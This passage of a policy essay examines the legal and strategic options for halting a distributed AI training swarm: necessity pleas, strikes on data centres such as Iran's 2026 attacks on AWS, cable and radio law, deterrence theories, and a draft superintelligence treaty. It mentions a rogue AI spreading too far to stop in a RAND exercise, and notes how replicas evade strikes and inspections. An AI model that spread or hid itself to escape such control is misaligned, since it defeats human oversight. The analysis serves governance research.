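Uruguay would suffer little from losing two servers, so a government could easily show that it had not impaired Uruguay's essential interests. Imminence would be harder to show, because experts disagree widely about the dangers of advanced AI. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that environmental danger justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube. The court accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent, but only if it is sufficiently certain.

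Long's argument bears on the requirement that there be no other way. According to the Commission's commentary, a state cannot plead necessity if it has a lawful alternative, even one that is more expensive or less convenient. Exact verification would rule out derailment as an alternative, which would help the government's case a little, but the government could still ask Uruguay for help or buy the machine.

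Destroying the node must also protect the government's interest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that stopping one part of a distributed system stops the rest only if the rest depends on it. If 19 other nodes hold the same stage, losing the Uruguayan one changes almost nothing. The plea is much more plausible if officials can remove all 20 together. Most lawyers think the plea can never excuse force, so at best it would cover a deletion or an unarmed seizure.

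### When nobody knows who is responsible

A government must know which state wronged it before using countermeasures, and who attacked it before using force in self-defence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise handled a crisis in which this was unclear. In four runs of the exercise, they acted as the US president's main security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

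They wanted incompatible responses, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that existing capabilities were inadequate. Some feared that if a rogue AI was responsible, it had already spread too far for an effective response. Their priorities were faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

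Although four runs of an exercise can't predict what a real government would do, the participants were right that so much depends on attribution, because who directed an attack also affects which responses are lawful. An attack directed by China could justify self-defence against China, but if no state directed the attack, the United States would have to rely on other states' consent, Security Council authorisation or a disputed legal argument.

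### Data centres in wartime

Once states are at war, a separate body of law limits what they may attack, whether or not the war itself is legal. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) allows an attack on an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but uses much the same definition. It also treats some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities, as military targets, but many other states disagree.

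A node that trains a commercial model is a civilian object, but it could become a lawful target if the enemy's forces used the model to plan operations. A data centre or power station that serves both soldiers and civilians could also be a lawful target, but the attacker must call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack could cause a lot of civilian harm at a data centre that hospitals rely on, and very little at an empty office.

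Experts disagree about whether data count as an object. If data don't, deleting a civilian model's weights in wartime might not count as an attack. If Uruguay stayed neutral, the warring states would generally have to leave a node there alone.

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 are the best evidence of what such attacks achieve. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and fire-fighting caused water damage. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that this was the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre.

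Cloud customers often protect themselves by keeping copies in several availability zones, which are separate sites in the same region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this failed in the Emirates because the strikes knocked out two of the three zones at once. The apps Careem and Talabat and several financial services went down or ran badly. They soon recovered, according to EnterpriseAM, a news site that itself had to move to another Amazon region and restore missing data from its own computers.

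The data centres took far longer to recover than the services. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the Emirates to take several more months, and its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*). Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that in September the Bahrain region was still effectively offline and Amazon had given up on recovering data held only in one of the Emirati zones. By then most customers were operating from other regions, using backups or data they had copied.

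A strike can therefore destroy weights stored in only one place, but a swarm with replicas or a recent checkpoint on another continent would recover much as Amazon's customers did.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon's data centres because the company supported the American military. The data centres would be lawful targets only if those particular buildings contributed to military action. Iran would also need a legal justification for using force in the Emirates and Bahrain at all.

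### Radio, cables and nuclear explosions

States have much more freedom to cut their own communications than those of other states. Under the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, a member may cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security. It may also suspend its international service altogether if it immediately notifies the other members. Uruguay could therefore disconnect the node or even the whole country.

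The same treaty bans harmful interference with other countries' radio services, so a foreign government could not normally jam the node's satellite link lawfully in peacetime. Uruguay could object if a satellite company served the node without a licence. Iran made this complaint about Starlink, and the ITU's Radio Regulations Board agreed, but terminals kept working in Iran.

A foreign government might instead cut undersea cables. An 1884 convention and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea require states to make it an offence to break cables on the high seas, whether deliberately or through negligence. These rules mainly cover ships and individuals, and lawyers disagree about how far they bind governments. But a government that cut a cable would still interfere with other states' freedom to lay and use cables. The 1884 convention does not restrict states at war, but many cables serve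 several countries, so neutral states would probably lose connections too.

The treaties are stricter about nuclear explosions in space, which would produce the electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer considered. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space or under water. The United States, Britain and Russia belong to it, but China and France do not. The United States has long held that the treaty doesn't cover the use of nuclear weapons in war, although the text contains no such exception.

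The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which probably doesn't cover a warhead that a missile carries briefly through space. A later treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never entered into force. Even if a government avoided these treaties, the ban on force would still apply, because an electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics in many countries that had nothing to do with the swarm.

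### Deterrence without a single target

Some strategists expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects whether or not the law allows it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would disable the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

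In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest fully automated AI research as one red line, and want states to agree on verification and on increasingly severe responses. They also argue that a bid for dominance through AI could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Existing law gives this argument little support, but they expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes.

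Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI progress is gradual and, unlike a nuclear attack, offers no unmistakable moment to respond. The saboteur also couldn't be sure of success and might start a war. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't see each other's progress well enough. A government might mistake a rival's chip purchases for a race to superintelligence and attack needlessly, or it might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that took far less hardware than its American rivals.

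Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND raise a more basic problem. A threatened state loses its AI project whether it gives in or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it may as well carry on developing it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their theory depends on preventing a rival's success rather than punishing the rival, so the saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable. They also point out that states deter attacks on power grids without precise red lines. Both points are fair, but their answer to Rehman is less convincing. They argue that threats would force a state determined to race to divert resources into protecting its project, but that would slow the race without necessarily preventing it.

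The theory applies poorly to a swarm. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on frontier development needing billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide. Wildeford and Delaney list decentralised training as one reason sabotage might fail. According to AI Frontiers, the original proposal left this problem to AI-assisted verification in the "far future".

A swarm also has no leader who can back down, and the threat to each participant is small. If a state threatens to destroy 20 of the 640 nodes and nobody knows which, each owner of a $500,000 machine has about a 3 per cent chance of losing it. That is an expected loss of roughly $16,000, whereas the owner of a single large data centre under threat would expect to lose all of it.

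Threatening the countries that host the nodes would make more sense, because they can search for the machines and order shutdowns. But a state gains no special power from having part of a swarm on its territory, so its rivals have less reason to fear it. They would worry more that nobody could control the model. The host should worry about that too, so states would have better reasons to cooperate than to threaten each other. A swarm that one state secretly directed would be different, since that state could call it off.

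Researchers at RAND have proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests combining mutual restraint with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient so that rivals would gain less by attacking it. That might make war less likely, but it would also make a dangerous project harder to halt.

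### A treaty with its own enforcement

States could settle some of these questions in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Rahman's simulation tests the treaty's limits. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Under these limits, INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would all have needed approval, but none would have been banned.

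Members would have to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. The definition includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", even if far apart. Pluralis-8B averaged about 7.5 × 10^15 operations a second, which would take about 19 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed. The whole swarm, including the graphics cards in people's homes, would therefore probably have counted as one cluster. Inspectors would still have to find those cards, and small sites like those in Rahman's simulation could go unreported.

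| Step | Terms in the draft |
|---|---|
| Registering clusters | Within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and approval by the treaty's technical body |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Consensus of the executive council, then access within 24 hours; at most 20 inspections a year in each country |
| Answering a complaint | Acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days |
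| Punishing a violation | Closer monitoring, loss of hardware or sanctions |
| Sabotage, seizure or military attack | Credible evidence of a violation; normally a last resort |

The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, so either could block an inspection. The limit of 20 inspections a year also suits large data centres better than swarms. If the 640 nodes were spread over five countries, inspecting them all would take more than six years. National police could search many more sites, but these inspections are meant for cases where other countries don't trust the national authorities.

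Limiting how much data can enter and leave each group of chips would reduce the need for inspections. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a slow link to the outside. Such a group could answer text requests but not exchange gradients with other groups. The limit would have to be tight to stop compressed updates like Covenant-72B's, and it would work only at sites that inspectors knew about.

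The draft calls its harshest measures "Protective Actions". A member could use them against anyone breaking the limits, including a state outside the treaty. The member would have to keep civilian harm as low as practicable, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat ended. The other members would agree not to treat the attack as aggression. A state could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and could still face attack if it resumed dangerous work.

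Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states are willing to take such steps, but not that they are legal.

The treaty would change the legal position among its members, because a state's consent can make an otherwise illegal act lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent to force in advance, though members of the African Union have given the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. For action against non-members, the draft treaty relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action, a broader claim than most lawyers accept. If Uruguay had not joined, the treaty would give nobody a new right to act against the node there.
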